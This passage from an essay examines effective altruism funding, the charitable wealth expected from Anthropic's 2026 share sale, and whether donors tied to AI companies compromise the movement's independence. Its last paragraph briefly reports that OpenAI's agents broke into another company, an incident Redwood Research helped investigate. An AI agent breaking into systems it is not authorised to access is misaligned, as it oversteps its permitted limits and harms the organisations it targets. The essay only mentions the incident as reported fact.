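Giving by the other donors is more informative. Leaving out Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, Moore's organisations moved about $340 million in 2024 and $490 million in 2025. Roughly 30% went to catastrophic risks in the first year and 20% in the second, or about $102 million and $98 million. Hardly any of the increase in total giving seems to have gone to preventing catastrophe, even though *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published in 2025. The percentages are so rough that giving to catastrophic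 risks could have risen or fallen by tens of millions of dollars, and the book came out only in September, so it had little time to affect donations. Still, a surge of frightened donors on the scale of Coefficient Giving's would have shown up in these figures.

Part of the reason may be practical. Someone scared by a video about malaria can look up GiveWell and find out what $5,000 will buy. Moore notes that the only evaluator of this kind for AI risk is Founders Pledge, which mainly serves entrepreneurs, though several grantmakers work in the field. Fear-appeal research suggests that a warning works better when people can see an effective response, and a small donor worried about AI has trouble finding one. A fund that collects small donations for AI safety could cheaply test the effect of urgency by varying its December emails, if it also checked whether the people it alarmed gave again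 the next year.

### Anthropic's new fortunes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Much of the new wealth is supposed to go to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out where the charitable money would come from. The table values all of it at the offer price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
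|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company | $70 billion | The company owns the fund and has set no timetable for payments |
| Employees' pledged shares, with the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | Most can't sell or give away their shares until spring 2027, and some will use accounts that never have to pay out |
| The seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | The pledges are not binding, and the founders have not settled on recipients |

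The first two rows add up to about $136 billion, nearly 70 times the money that all of Moore's organisations moved in 2025. Each $1 change in the share price changes that total by about $1.6 billion. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day and $87.64 two trading days later.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to causes that effective altruists favour. Moore expects a good deal to, because some of the new rich took the 10% Pledge as students or gave to GiveWell for years. Torres also expects this, but dreads it. The first gifts and plans have been more ordinary. Anthropic promised $50 million to charities around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and a charity called GLIDE. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that at least one founder planned to give to a government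 savings scheme for American children. Pollard also quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis as saying that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe".

Even a small fraction of the founders' pledged $112 billion would greatly increase the movement's funding. If they gave 1% of it each year to the kinds of charities Moore counts, those charities would get $1.1 billion a year from them, more than half of what they received in total in 2025.

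### Donors with a stake in AI companies

This money raises the worry that a movement which warns about AI companies will depend on people whom an AI company has made rich. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks it already does. In one version of the argument, effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top priority, so some of them joined AI companies, which became enormously valuable. The staff now donate their shares to charities, including ones that evaluate AI companies and advise governments on how to regulate them.

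This can affect what people say even if no donor gives orders. A government that halted the training of more powerful models would probably reduce Anthropic's value. If the share price halved, the total of the first two rows in the table would fall by about $68 billion, money that might have paid for bednets and research. Someone who hopes this money will fund their charity therefore has a reason other than greed to find arguments against a halt persuasive. Coefficient Giving says that much of the funding it expects depends on "some extremely volatile assets".

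People also move between the funders and the companies. At the end of October 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had led research on how much is at stake in powerful AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says that he speaks only for himself and that he showed the essay to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it.

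Jacobin makes a different complaint, that AI safety money mostly circulates among effective altruists as fellowships, conferences and jobs. It notes that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted over the FTX fraud. The magazine has good grounds for saying that a small community awards and receives a lot of this money. Its argument that Anthropic's valuation shows AI safety is no longer neglected is much less convincing. Investors are paying for the profits they expect from AI, and a company can be worth $1.5 trillion even if very few people check whether its products are safe.

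Defenders reply that the belief came before the money, since Yudkowsky's institute began working on the dangers of AI in 2005, when nobody could get rich from it. The belief did come first, but the ties to industry are nearly as old. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Thiel, according to Campos and Schiff, and Thiel became the company's first investor while he was the institute's lead donor.

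The funders have also taken precautions. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but another remains if the non-profit's grants still depend on the value of the shares. Coefficient Giving has more than doubled the money it directs on behalf of other donors, and Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely on a single funder. But having more donors does little to reduce dependence on Anthropic if they all hold its shares.

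The most useful evidence would be about what the donations fund. PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, while Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 alone. This gap could be because donors with ties to the industry avoid groups that threaten it, or because they agree with Leicht that a protest movement would do more harm than good, or doubt that PauseAI could use more money well. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, so the company is willing to fund campaigns for some kinds of regulation, though it is not known to be willing to fund one for a halt.

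Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory funded by Coefficient Giving, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which shows that at least one of Coefficient Giving's grantees will examine a leading AI company in public. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so the case is little evidence of how grantees would treat Anthropic. Researchers could test this by comparing public statements about both companies from organisations that rely on Anthropic shareholders and from similar ones that don't, starting with statements made before the shares could be sold. If the first group became less critical of Anthropic after spring 2027, but not of OpenAI, that would support the critics' view.
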